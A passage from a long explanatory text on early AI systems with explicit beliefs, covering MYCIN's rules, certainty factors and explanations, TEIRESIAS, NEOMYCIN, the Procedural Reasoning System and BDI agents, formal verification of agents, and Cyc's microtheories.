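| The identity of the organism | `RULE003` can suggest an identity but requires the organism's category. |
| The category of the organism | `RULE037` can suggest a category but requires the four conditions above. |
| Whether the patient caught the infection in hospital | No rule settles this, so MYCIN asks the doctor. |

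STRIPS, Shakey's planner, also worked backwards from a goal, but it could stop once it had a plan that worked. MYCIN tried every rule about the organism's identity, because several pieces of weak evidence might together be strong.

### Adding up uncertain evidence

The 0.8 in `RULE037` is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly a rule's conditions support its conclusion. The scale runs from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). If the conditions are themselves uncertain, the engine multiplies the rule's factor by their certainty, so a rule with a factor of 0.8 adds 0.4 when its conditions have a certainty of 0.5.

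When two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors CF1 and CF2, MYCIN combines them as follows:

CF = CF1 + CF2(1 − CF1)

Factors of 0.7 and 0.4 combine to give 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.82. The first rule falls 0.3 short of full certainty, and the second closes 40% of that gap. The order doesn't matter, because 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6 is also 0.82. In one consultation, the certainty that an organism was *E. coli* rose from 0.47 to 0.55 and then to 0.74 as three rules took effect.

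The meaning of these numbers is less clear. Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, compared them with the likelihood ratio, λ, which measures how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Heckerman found that the original definition of certainty factors was inconsistent with the way MYCIN combined them, and showed that definitions based on λ would fit. One such definition, for positive evidence, is CF = 1 − 1/λ. A factor of 0.7 then corresponds to a ratio of about 3.3, and 0.4 to about 1.7. Multiplying the ratios gives about 5.6, which converts back to 0.82, the same value MYCIN gets by combining the two factors.

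But this multiplication is valid in probability theory only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, both among patients for whom the hypothesis is true and among patients for whom it is false. The rules must also form a tree, so that no fact is counted twice by supporting the same conclusion through two routes. Heckerman stressed that these assumptions rarely hold. For example, one MYCIN rule gives 0.4 for *E. coli* if a patient with bacterial meningitis is taking steroids, and another gives 0.75 if the patient's white blood count is very low. Together they give 0.85. But some cancer patients take steroids alongside drugs that lower the white count, so the two facts often occur together, and the second adds less than the formula assumes.

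Edward Shortliffe, who designed MYCIN, later accepted much of this criticism. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, he and Heckerman recommended belief networks, which represent the dependencies between facts and follow the rules of probability.

The certainty factors, the numbers in the rules, also mixed two kinds of judgement. William Clancey, a computer scientist who joined the project in 1975, studied the rules for a teaching program. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, Clancey (1983) reports that a certainty factor often reflected both how likely a disease was and how important it was to consider that disease when choosing treatment. Someone who reads 0.4 in a rule therefore can't tell how much of it reflects probability and how much reflects caution.

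### Reading the reasons off the rules

A doctor could type WHY instead of answering one of MYCIN's questions. When a doctor did this after being asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, MYCIN looked up the rule that had led to the question and what that rule would help to establish. It printed that the answer would help determine the organism's category, then listed the three conditions of `RULE037` it had already established, the remaining condition, and the conclusion that would follow. If the doctor typed WHY again, MYCIN moved one step up the chain of rules and displayed `RULE003`, which needed the category to identify the organism.

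The doctor could use HOW to trace a conclusion back to the rule or answer it came from. MYCIN numbered each condition it printed, so typing "HOW 1.3" showed how it had concluded that the organism could grow with or without oxygen. It replied that `RULE027` had assigned 0.8 to this conclusion and 0.2 to the possibility that the organism grew only without oxygen. When the doctor used HOW to ask about the dye test, MYCIN printed "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor had answered.

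MYCIN could answer because it recorded every goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, and the condition on which each unsuccessful rule had failed. This record also let it explain what it had not done. In one session that Clancey reproduces, the user asks whether MYCIN had considered that the patient might be taking steroids. MYCIN replies that `RULE543` could have used that fact, but another rule had already concluded that the patient had not received steroids.

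MYCIN generated the wording of its explanations from the rules themselves. It stored each rule as a list in the programming language LISP. The conclusion of `RULE009`, for example, is `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)`. The engine ran this list to conclude, with a factor of 0.8, that the organism was *Neisseria*. A separate routine put the entries of the same list into a sentence template for `CONCLUDE` and printed the result in English. If an expert replaced `NEISSERIA` with another organism, the advice and the explanation would both change. The explanation of a rule therefore always matched the rule that the engine ran, provided the templates were right.

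This guarantee did not extend to the engine. Scott and colleagues wrote a separate routine for each type of question and built into it what they knew about how the engine worked, rather than trying to make the program read the engine's code. If a programmer changed the engine and forgot to update these routines, MYCIN could print the correct rule with a false account of why the engine had tried it.

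### Tracing a wrong conclusion to a missing rule

Randall Davis, another member of the project, used the same kind of record to correct the knowledge base. His 1979 paper, *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, describes TEIRESIAS, a program that helped a medical expert find the source of a wrong conclusion and repair it without writing code.

In Davis's example, MYCIN concluded that a patient's blood infection came from *E. coli* or *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert answered that *Pseudomonas* should not be on the list and that *Klebsiella pneumoniae* and a type of *Proteus* were missing. TEIRESIAS started with *Pseudomonas* and displayed `RULE184`, the rule that had led to that conclusion. The expert thought the rule was correct but its first condition, that the organism's category is unknown, should have been false because the category should have been Enterobacteriaceae.

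TEIRESIAS then showed two rules that could have established this category and marked the condition that had made each one fail. The expert approved both rules and agreed that neither should have applied to this patient, so a rule had to be missing.

The expert typed a new rule in English, and TEIRESIAS translated it into LISP and back into English for approval. The first translation wrongly produced two conditions for each line, so the expert deleted the extra ones. TEIRESIAS also compared the new rule with existing rules about an organism's category. Most of the rules that mentioned the infection and the site of the sample also mentioned where the organism had entered the body, so TEIRESIAS suggested adding a condition that this organism had entered through the gut. The expert agreed.

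TEIRESIAS then ran the case again with the doctor's original answers. *Pseudomonas* disappeared from the list and both missing organisms appeared. The new rule had supplied the category, which stopped `RULE184` from applying and allowed another rule to suggest the two organisms.

`RULE184`'s conclusion depended partly on MYCIN lacking a piece of information, so adding one belief removed another. Nobody could have predicted this from the text of the new rule, which doesn't mention *Pseudomonas*. Rerunning the case revealed the effect for one patient but not for others. Davis acknowledged that he had only briefly considered how a new rule would affect the rest of the knowledge base.

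Davis had created the fault by deleting a rule, so the example shows only that TEIRESIAS could help an expert find a single gap in an otherwise sound knowledge base. He recommended the method for the later stages of construction, after experts and programmers had done most of the work. That work could take several person-years, and Cyc, a later project to write down common sense by hand, took far more.

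### Ten cases and eight judges

The group's first evaluation, on blood infections, was hard to interpret because the judges knew which advice came from the program and disagreed about the best treatment. In a second evaluation, published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in September 1979, the judges were not told which advice came from the program. A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods selected ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*). The cases had to include viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis.

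MYCIN and eight people at Stanford recommended drugs for each case from the same written summary. The people were five faculty specialists, a research fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a doctor still in training) and a medical student. Including the treatment each patient actually received, there were ten prescriptions per case. Eight specialists from other institutions judged all of them in random order and a standard format, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer. They marked each prescription as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative or unacceptable. The first two marks count as acceptable in the table.

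| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, out of 80 | Cases where most judges accepted the treatment, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
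| Faculty specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The result supports the claim that MYCIN chose drugs for meningitis about as well as specialists did. It is only weak evidence that MYCIN was better, because its lead over the best specialist was two ratings out of 80. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but the low scores at the bottom of the table contributed much to that difference. They named the small number of cases as the study's main limitation.

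MYCIN's score of 65% partly reflects disagreement among the judges. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed only penicillin. The other four judges added a second drug and marked penicillin alone as unacceptable. The doctors who treated the patients also missed no treatable organism, but often by giving several drugs at once. In six of the cases where they gave two or three drugs, one or none would have been enough.

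### Why hospitals did not use it

The builders had intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did. They retired its medical knowledge base in 1978, before the favourable results were published. *Major Lessons from This Work* attributes the decision to what they had learned from the project about introducing such a program into clinical work, not to the quality of its advice. Yu and colleagues had left open whether doctors would accept the program, whether it would improve patients' care, what it would cost and what its legal implications would be.

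MYCIN's design also limited when it could help a doctor. Clancey and Letsinger (1981), in *NEOMYCIN*, point out that the doctor had to suspect meningitis and order the laboratory tests before using MYCIN, which contained little knowledge about other causes of a headache and fever. The doctor then had to answer many questions; in one consultation that Clancey reproduces, the 39th was whether the patient had burns.

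### What the rules left out

Clancey's teaching program, GUIDON, used MYCIN's rules as its subject matter. Students need to learn how to approach a case as well as which rule applies. Clancey found that the rules, though effective and readable, left out much of how to approach a case. The rule about alcoholism is an example.

| Clause of `RULE535` | What the clause is for |
|---|---|
| 1. The infection is meningitis. | It limits where the rule applies. |
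| 2. There is only circumstantial evidence. | It leaves cases with laboratory evidence to a companion rule. |
| 3. The meningitis is bacterial. | It limits the rule further, once the program has established meningitis. |
| 4. The patient is over 17. | It keeps the program from asking whether a child is an alcoholic. |
| 5. The patient is an alcoholic. | This is the actual evidence for the conclusion. |
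| Then the cause may be *Diplococcus pneumoniae* (0.3) or *E. coli* (0.2). | |

The order of the five clauses doesn't affect the rule's logical meaning. But the engine checked them from top to bottom, so if someone had swapped the last two, MYCIN could have asked about a four-year-old's drinking. The order of clauses 1 and 3 also made it establish meningitis before considering whether the meningitis was bacterial. Moving from general to specific diagnoses is a sensible strategy, but in Cummins's terms, MYCIN executed it without representing it. The system contained no statement of the strategy, and no statement that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

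Other features of the order had no medical purpose. When several rules were relevant to the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. Someone reading the rules could not tell whether this order was deliberate.

The medical reasons were missing too. One rule barred MYCIN from prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight, but it didn't include the reason, which is that the drug accumulates in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. A doctor who knows this may decide to break the rule when the infection could kill the child. MYCIN could not weigh the two harms. Clancey gives another example from the San Francisco Bay Area, where a fungal meningitis appeared unexpectedly. People normally caught the fungus by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but unusual winds had carried it to the Bay Area. Unlike a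 doctor who understood how the disease spread, a program that only associated it with travel could not make sense of these cases.

Clancey found that doctors very often could not explain why the rules they followed were correct, so the experts had not necessarily held these reasons back. The labels in the rules were also less clear than they looked. MYCIN's term "significance" gradually came to cover both evidence of an infection and the absence of contamination in a sample, so a reader could find the word in a rule and still misunderstand the belief.

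Clancey credits the uniform rule format with making MYCIN quick to build and test, and notes that writing the knowledge down made it possible to examine and improve it. His own criticism depended on this. He could identify the purpose of the age clause because the clause was written down, though he needed many hours with the original authors to work out what other clauses were for.

### Making the strategy explicit

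Clancey and Reed Letsinger rebuilt the knowledge base as a new system, NEOMYCIN. They replaced the hidden strategy with meta-rules, rules about how to use other rules. When two possible diagnoses differ in some feature of the disease process, such as its location, one meta-rule directs the program to ask a question that distinguishes between them. The rule doesn't name any disease, so the same strategy could in principle guide diagnosis in other fields.

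The medical facts went into separate structures. A tree of diseases recorded, for example, that tuberculous meningitis is a kind of chronic meningitis. Causal rules linked symptoms to their possible causes, and trigger rules prompted the program to consider a diagnosis. Screening rules replaced clauses such as the one about age.

In a sample case, a four-year-old boy has double vision, which triggers the hypothesis of meningitis. NEOMYCIN later also considers a brain abscess. Both are infections of the central nervous system, but an abscess affects one particular place, so the program asks whether the boy has signs of localized damage. Before asking about leukaemia, it asks more generally whether anything has weakened his resistance to infection. Structures that people can read determine this order, and changing the meta-rules would change which questions the program asks.

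Clancey and Letsinger report that early runs of NEOMYCIN gave results comparable to MYCIN's with fewer questions, although this version usually had only one or two rules for each diagnosis. Some of its strategy was still implicit in the order of its meta-rules. That order made NEOMYCIN consider related diagnoses at the same level before more specific ones, and Clancey acknowledged that this preference was not stated anywhere in the system.

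### A reason for the rule, or the reason for the advice

NEOMYCIN's meta-rules affected what it did, but a medical justification could be just as readable and have no effect. Clancey wrote a program that printed reasons for MYCIN's 40 rules for diagnosing bacterial meningitis. For the alcoholism rule, it explained that alcoholics may breathe secretions from the mouth and throat into their lungs, which lets organisms in. This is useful to a student, but MYCIN did not use it to reach a diagnosis and would have given the same advice if it had been false. The explanation had no more effect than the comment `% the sky is blue` in a Prolog program that prints "It's yellow."

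False explanations can be helpful. Medical students learned to associate low glucose in the spinal fluid with bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have since discredited this account, but it still works as a memory aid. *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) concluded that justifications for rules are reconstructed after the fact. They help people understand why someone wrote a rule and how to improve it, but they do not prove it correct.

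MYCIN's answers to WHY came from the rules it was using at the time, so they were tied to its behaviour in a way that a language model's stated reasons may not be. A doctor could rely on them to learn which rule had led to a question, and an expert could correct that rule and expect the program to act on the correction. Both still had to look outside the program to judge whether the rule was good medicine.

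## The Procedural Reasoning System: beliefs, goals and plans in a changing world

MYCIN could treat the facts about a patient as fixed for the length of a consultation. A robot in a busy building can't do this, because its surroundings may change while it is deciding what to do. In the 1980s, researchers at SRI, which had built Shakey, designed the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), which acts on explicit beliefs but can drop a task when one of those beliefs changes. Georgeff and Lansky (1987) described PRS in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning* and tested it on a robot called Flakey.

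The system's designers objected that most planning programs worked out a whole course of action before making the first move. Such a plan has to settle details that nobody can know in advance. For example, a driver going to the airport finds out on the way which lane to take and when to slow down. Planning from scratch is also slow and often unnecessary, because people already know good procedures and can write them down.

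PRS has a library of plans written by people, a database of current beliefs, a set of goals, and a record of its intentions, which are the plans it has chosen to carry out. An interpreter, its inference engine, connects these four parts. Most steps in a plan are themselves goals, such as leaving the room, and the interpreter chooses how to achieve each one only when it reaches that step.

### Why a system needs intentions

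Georgeff and Lansky discussed their work with the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that intentions have a role of their own in reasoning and cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. Someone who has decided to take the nine o'clock train, for example, stops comparing trains with buses and starts thinking about how to get to the station.

In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) gave an engineering reason for the same view. A system that recalculates its best action after every change may spend all its time calculating, while one that carries out every decision to the end may continue after the decision has stopped making sense. They proposed storing current decisions separately and reconsidering them only after a significant change. This is the belief-desire-intention (BDI) design. Engineers call such a program an agent, meaning that it senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions.

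The designer decides how firmly an agent keeps to its intentions. A single-minded agent accepts new beliefs and drops an intention if they show that the intention can no longer succeed. An open-minded agent also drops intentions when its desires change. A blindly committed agent rejects any new belief or desire that conflicts with its intentions. Blind commitment would defeat much of the purpose of explicit beliefs, because the agent could refuse an engineer's correction.

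### One pass through the loop

Georgeff and Lansky imagined a robot assistant on a space station. In the table, the robot is on its way to fetch a wrench when one of the station's jets fails.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| Perceive | The robot detects a warning light for the jet. |
| Update beliefs | The interpreter adds the fault to the database. |
| Find plans | It looks for plans whose conditions match the current beliefs and goals, and finds one for diagnosing jet faults. |
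| Choose | A plan about how to rank tasks puts the fault ahead of the wrench. |
| Commit | The interpreter adds the diagnosis plan to the intentions and suspends the trip to fetch the wrench. |
| Act | The robot carries out the next step of the diagnosis. |
| Reconsider | The interpreter checks for new beliefs and goals, and drops any intention that has succeeded or become impossible. Once the robot has dealt with the fault, it goes back to fetching the wrench. |

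Flakey did much of this in SRI's corridors. It planned a route, found its way out of a room and along the hallways, and stopped when something blocked its path completely. When someone typed in a simulated jet fault, it interrupted its journey to diagnose the problem.

The loop has to run quickly, which limits how much the agent can deduce. Rao and Georgeff rejected a theorem prover like Shakey's because nobody can say in advance how long a proof will take. In their practical version, the database holds only simple facts about the present, with no "if" or "or". It could record that a door leads from R1 to R2, but not Shakey's general belief that every such door also leads back. Programmers have to put such general knowledge into the plans. An engineer can therefore read nearly everything the agent believes about its current situation in the database, but has to study the plans to learn how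 the agent will act.

### Closing a valve when another is jammed

Rao later reduced the main ideas of PRS to a small programming language called AgentSpeak. Each plan has a trigger, a condition and a list of actions. Suppose that valves v1 and v2 are one after the other on the pipe from a fuel tank, so that closing either of them stops the flow. A plan in the style of AgentSpeak could be:

`+!stop_flow(T) : on_pipe(V,T) & not jammed(V) <- close(V).`

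The sign `+!` marks a new goal. Under this plan, if the agent acquires the goal of stopping the flow from tank T, believes that valve V is on that tank's pipe, and does not believe that V is jammed, it should close V. The table shows two runs of the plan, in which the interpreter tries v1 before v2.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | `on_pipe(v1,tank)`, `on_pipe(v2,tank)` | The same two, and `jammed(v1)` |
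| New goal | `stop_flow(tank)` | `stop_flow(tank)` |
| Checking the condition | v1 meets it. | v1 fails it, but v2 meets it. |
| Action | `close(v1)` | `close(v2)` |

Adding one belief changes the action, and nobody has to edit the plan, so the behaviour is cognitively penetrable in Pylyshyn's sense.

The condition `not jammed(V)` requires only that the agent has no belief that the valve is jammed. If v1 had jammed without anyone noticing, the agent would still try to close it. If the agent believed that both valves had jammed, this plan would not apply, so the programmer would need to supply another plan, perhaps one that alerts the crew.

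### Faults on the Space Shuttle

In *Monitoring and Control of Spacecraft Systems Using Procedural Reasoning*, Georgeff and Ingrand applied PRS to the Space Shuttle's reaction control system, a set of small jets that turn the spacecraft. Astronauts open and close the system's valves with switches on a panel, and an indicator for each switch shows the valve's position.

One of the two copies of PRS contained the procedures for handling malfunctions, much as they appear in the Shuttle's manuals, and the other handled gauges, switches and indicators. To close a valve, the second copy asked an astronaut to move the switch, and it recorded the valve as closed only after the indicator showed that it was. A valve takes about two seconds to move, so the switch and the indicator briefly don't match even when nothing is wrong. The mismatch triggered a separate plan, which waited up to ten seconds for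 the two to match before warning the crew.

In one test, a pressure gauge on a propellant tank stuck at 170 pounds per square inch (psi) while a second gauge showed the normal 245. The low reading set off an alarm, and the malfunction program requested the true pressure from the gauge program. By default, the gauge program would have averaged the two readings and passed on the false belief that the pressure was 207 psi. But it also had a plan for checking gauges that disagree, and another that put safety checks ahead of other tasks. It therefore waited a few seconds in case the disagreement was temporary, concluded that the gauge reading 170 was faulty, and returned 245. The malfunction program then dismissed the alarm.

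In MYCIN, this kind of strategy was implicit in the order of the rules' clauses, whereas here an engineer could read and change the priority given to safety checks. An engineer could also spot a weakness in the gauge plan, which assumed, as astronauts and mission controllers did, that a reading outside the normal range came from the faulty gauge. If the tank had really lost pressure and the other gauge had stuck at 245, the plan would have rejected the true reading.

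Georgeff and Ingrand ran these tests on a simulator they had built. They concluded that PRS could respond in time and handle several tasks at once, but their evidence was individual scenarios, not a success rate over many faults. They acknowledged that critical research problems had to be solved before PRS would be "reliable enough for use in actual space operations".

### Landing aircraft at Sydney

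An air traffic system called OASIS used PRS outside the laboratory. *The OASIS Air Traffic Management System* (Ljungberg and Lucas, 1992) describes how it helped the controller who decides the order in which aircraft land at Sydney airport. Each approaching aircraft had its own agent, with its own beliefs, goals and intentions. Five shared agents did jobs such as working out the landing order and estimating the wind.

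In one example, three aircraft have to land at least three minutes apart. OASIS assigns one of them a landing time of 01:03, a minute later than it would otherwise land, and suggests slowing its descent from 300 knots to 280. The controller agrees. The aircraft then passes a radio beacon a minute later than predicted. Its agent compares the two times and changes the speed instruction back to 300 knots, so the aircraft can still land at 01:03. If the speed change had not been enough, the agent would have requested a later landing time, and the aircraft behind would have needed one too.

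The agent that set the landing order was single-minded. It kept to its order despite changes in the wind until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed the next one could arrive on time.

By 1992 OASIS could handle a simulated peak period with 65 arrivals in three and a half hours. It later ran alongside the existing system at Sydney with live radar data, using up to 70 or 80 agents at a time. According to the developers' page, *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)*, the prototype successfully completed operational tests in April 1995 and could handle more than a hundred aircraft agents. These accounts show that a system with explicit beliefs could keep up with traffic at a major airport, but they include no measure of how much delay it saved. The developers planned a commercial version, but FlightGlobal later reported that Sydney was scheduling arrivals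 with a tool called Maestro. Ljungberg and Lucas had described a French system of that name as a conventional program.

Rao and Georgeff give one example of how much easier such systems are to change. When programmers replaced the Fortran rules in an air combat simulation with BDI plans, the time needed to change the simulated pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day.

### Proving what an agent will decide

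A BDI agent keeps its beliefs and intentions in separate data structures, so engineers can state a rule that connects the two and use another program to check that the agent never breaks it. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*, did this for agents written in GWENDOLEN, a language similar to AgentSpeak. In one example, a robot searches a collapsed building for survivors and sends their positions to a second robot, which lifts the rubble. They proved this property of the lifting robot:

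B human(x,y) ⇒ ◇(I free(human) ∨ B free(human))

B stands for "the robot believes", I for "the robot intends", ⇒ for "if ... then", ◇ for "eventually" and ∨ for "or". In words, if the robot believes that a human is at position (x,y), then eventually it will intend to free the human or believe that the human is free.

The symbols B and I refer to specific parts of the program. The robot believes a statement if the statement follows from its stored beliefs by the language's rules of inference. It intends something if that is one of its goals and it has selected a plan to achieve it.

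They established the property by model checking, which examines every possible run of a system, whereas ordinary testing tries only some. The engineers first list the perceptions and messages that the agent could receive. The model checker then runs the agent's actual code. Whenever new information could arrive, it saves the program's state, tries one combination of inputs and follows the consequences, then returns to the saved state and tries the next. With three yes-or-no perceptions, there are eight combinations to try at each point.

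The checker looks for a counterexample, which here would be a run in which the robot comes to believe that a human is at some position, but from then on never intends to free the human and never believes that the human is free. The number of states has to be finite, so every run eventually either stops or returns to a state that the checker has already visited. If the checker has followed every branch and found no counterexample, the property holds for all the inputs on the engineers' list.

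Dennis and colleagues also used this method on a satellite controller that its developers had already tested in simulation and on hardware. The checker found situations for which the agent had no suitable plan. In one, the agent had repaired a thruster by switching fuel lines, then received a report that the thruster had broken again. The team added plans to cover these cases.

### Vehicles that drive in a line

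Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*, applied the method to platoons, lines of vehicles in which a professional driver leads and the others follow automatically. To join, a vehicle must get the leader's agreement before it changes lane. The researchers proved that if the joining vehicle's agent never believes it has this agreement, it never starts the lane change.

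An agent that never did anything would satisfy this rule, so Kamali and colleagues also proved that a vehicle which asks to join, receives agreement and is not yet in the right lane will eventually start to change lanes. They checked the same agent code that controlled the vehicles in their simulation, so the result did not depend on a simplified copy of the agent.

Checking quickly becomes harder as the number of things that can happen grows. Checking the platoon agent took around 12 hours. When the team added two procedures to handle communication delays, the checker could no longer verify any property, so they left those procedures out. It also couldn't handle a whole platoon or measure time, so they built a simpler model by hand for those purposes. Dennis and colleagues met the same problem with the satellite. It took 10 seconds to prove that the satellite would come to believe it was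 holding its position, provided that no thruster failed and its manoeuvres worked. When any of three thrusters could fail, it took 79 minutes to prove only that the satellite would come to believe either that it was holding its position or that a thruster had broken.

Explicit beliefs therefore let engineers prove things about an agent's decisions, but so far only for fairly small programs. Engineers can also state and check rules about a neural network's inputs and outputs. But to check a rule about what the network believes, they need a reliable way to tell, in every state, whether it believes a given proposition.

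### True beliefs are a separate matter

These proofs cover the choices an agent makes given its beliefs, not whether those beliefs are true. If a radio fault leads a vehicle to believe that the leader has agreed when it has not, the vehicle may change lane into a gap that doesn't exist and still obey the rule that Kamali and colleagues proved.

Dennis and colleagues chose this limit deliberately. An ordinary safety proof tries to show that nothing bad ever happens, which they write as □¬bad, where □ means "always" and ¬ means "not". They instead check □B¬bad, where B means "the agent believes", so the proof shows that the agent always believes nothing bad is happening. An agent with broken sensors could satisfy this during a collision. They argue that an ordinary safety proof requires a model of the physical world, and that such a model can hide assumptions from the proof's users. They leave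 the world out of the first proof so that they can add each assumption openly afterwards.

They did this for the robot that searches for survivors. They used a model checker to prove that if the robot never believes that it sees a human, it will eventually believe that it has visited every square of the search area. They then assumed that the robot believes it sees a human exactly when the two are in the same square, that its beliefs about its own position are correct, and that the human stays still. Under these assumptions, the result implies that the robot will find the human. Without the third assumption the proof fails, because the human might keep moving to squares that the robot has already left. Engineers can then test the sensors and motors separately, and people who use the robot can judge whether survivors are likely to move.

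### When a network supplies or holds the beliefs

Many newer agents learn some of the parts that programmers used to write. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, reviewed 98 papers on such designs and found that 50 used language models. In 81 of the 98, learned components represented beliefs, planned actions, or both. Only seven papers used learning for belief revision, and most of those dealt with turning new information into beliefs, not with resolving conflicts between beliefs. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that learning is rare in such steps because their results ideally need formal checking, and most learned models are hard to check. Their figures include agents that are not strictly belief-desire-intention (BDI) systems but whose parts they could match to the BDI design.

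How much an engineer can inspect depends on where the learned component is. In one design they describe, a neural network processes what the agent perceives, and its output becomes an explicit belief that the agent's plans can test. An engineer can still read that belief, change it and see which plan it triggers. A proof like the one Dennis and colleagues produced can also still hold, because it already allows for every perception on the engineers' list, whether true or false. But the engineer can't see why the network produced the belief. Networks are also sometimes too confident, and the system has to turn an uncertain output such as "probably jammed" into a belief that a plan can use.

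Engineers lose much more when the neural network itself holds the beliefs. As with any knowledge in the weights, they have no separate statement to read or delete, and a model checker has no list it can use to test whether the agent believes something. Agiollo and Omicini trace this approach to a 2007 design by Jiang and colleagues, in which an agent's beliefs about other agents' skills were part of a neural network that changed with experience. Some recent language agents instead keep their beliefs as written text, which people can read, but a language model decides what to do with that text, and no fixed rule ensures that it acts on it.

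## Cyc: writing common sense down by hand

MYCIN stored beliefs only about infections, and OASIS only about aircraft. MYCIN's alcoholism rule needed a clause about age because the program had no general beliefs about children. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began a project to supply such general beliefs. Its staff would write down what nearly everyone knows, one statement at a time, in a logical language that a computer could reason with. Lenat called the system Cyc, from "encyclopedia". The project began at a research consortium in Austin, Texas, and moved to a company, Cycorp, in the mid-1990s.

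In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) gives examples of the common-sense facts entered into the system. People have to be awake to eat. They can usually see each other's noses but not each other's hearts. Half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Encyclopedias leave such facts out because their writers assume that every reader knows them.

Lenat rejected the idea of a program that would learn common sense by reading, because he thought it would already need a good deal of common sense to read well enough to learn. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. A program has to know something about police and demonstrators to work this out. Lenat wrote that statistics about which words occur together would not settle such questions.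 He planned to enter about a million statements by hand and then, starting in the mid-1990s, have Cyc collect more by reading and learning.

### A statement in Cyc's language

Cyc's language, CycL, extends ordinary logic so that, among other things, one statement can be about another. Matuszek, Cabral and colleagues (2006), in *An Introduction to the Syntax and Content of Cyc*, use it to describe the day in December 1520 when Martin Luther burned a papal document in Wittenberg. One of their statements is:

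`(relationInstanceExistsMin BurningOfPapalBull attendees UniversityStudent 40)`

In words, at least forty university students attended the burning. Another statement classifies the burning as a social gathering, from which Cyc can conclude that it was an event and that it had attendees. The description also distinguishes the copy that Luther burned from the text it contained. Without that distinction, Cyc could conclude that the text itself no longer existed.

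Some statements restrict what people can enter. For example, `(arg1Isa biologicalMother Animal)` requires the first argument of `biologicalMother`, the offspring, to be an animal, so Cyc rejects the claim that Julia is the biological mother of a prime number.

To find missing knowledge, the staff read ordinary text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader's common sense. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". Readers know that "its" means the horse's, but they would take it to mean the barn's if "head" were replaced with "roof". A staff member would record that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then look for the most general version that was still normally true, such as "animals have heads". They would add that an animal normally has only one head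 and that two horses never share one.

### From six statements to a smile

Lenat and his co-author, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, illustrate Cyc's reasoning with the example of a person who sees their daughter take her first step. Cyc can work out whether the person is smiling from six general statements, two of which are in the first row.

| General statements | Conclusion about this case |
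|---|---|
| A daughter is one of a person's children. People love their children. | The person loves the daughter. |
| Someone who sees an event knows who did what. | The person knows that the daughter has walked. |
| A first step is a significant accomplishment. | The daughter has accomplished something significant. |
| People are happy to find out that someone they love has accomplished something significant. | The person is happy. |
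| People smile when something makes them happy. | The person is smiling. |

Cyc concludes that the person is smiling by assuming the opposite and combining that assumption with the other statements until two of them contradict each other. It then rejects the assumption. When asked why it reached its conclusion, Cyc gives this chain of steps. But some parents don't smile, and Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument, not a proof.

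The staff originally gave each statement a certainty factor, as MYCIN's builders had. Lenat abandoned this because nobody knew the true values, and dozens of people were making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc instead treats most statements as true by default, collects the arguments for and against a conclusion, and uses further rules to choose between them. It usually chooses the more specific argument. For example, if most Spaniards spoke Spanish at home but most people in a certain town spoke Basque, Cyc would conclude that a Spaniard from that town spoke Basque.

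### Contradictory views side by side

At first, Cyc's staff put all their statements into one pool and tried to word each so that it held everywhere. But a statement such as "people can see each other's noses" is false in total darkness. The staff later divided the pool into microtheories, which Cycorp (2021) defines as groups of statements that share a set of assumptions. One microtheory might assume daylight and healthy adults, while another, about darkness, contains the statement that people cannot see anything. Cyc can name several Jedi in the Star Wars microtheory, but if someone asks about the real world, it answers that there are none. By 2023, Cyc had about 10,000 named microtheories.

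Microtheories make contradictions much less dangerous by keeping conflicting statements from serving as premises in the same argument. A knowledge base that contradicts itself entails every statement, and one as large as Cyc's was bound to contain conflicts. When a new statement conflicted with an old one, a software tool alerted the author, who could often resolve the conflict by working out when each was true and moving them to different microtheories.

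Anyone who inspects Cyc therefore has to read each statement with its context. A statement about Jedi may be easy to find but have no effect on an answer about the real world. When Cyc uses a statement from one microtheory in another, it also has to include any assumptions the two do not share.

### Why one theorem prover became 1,100 reasoners

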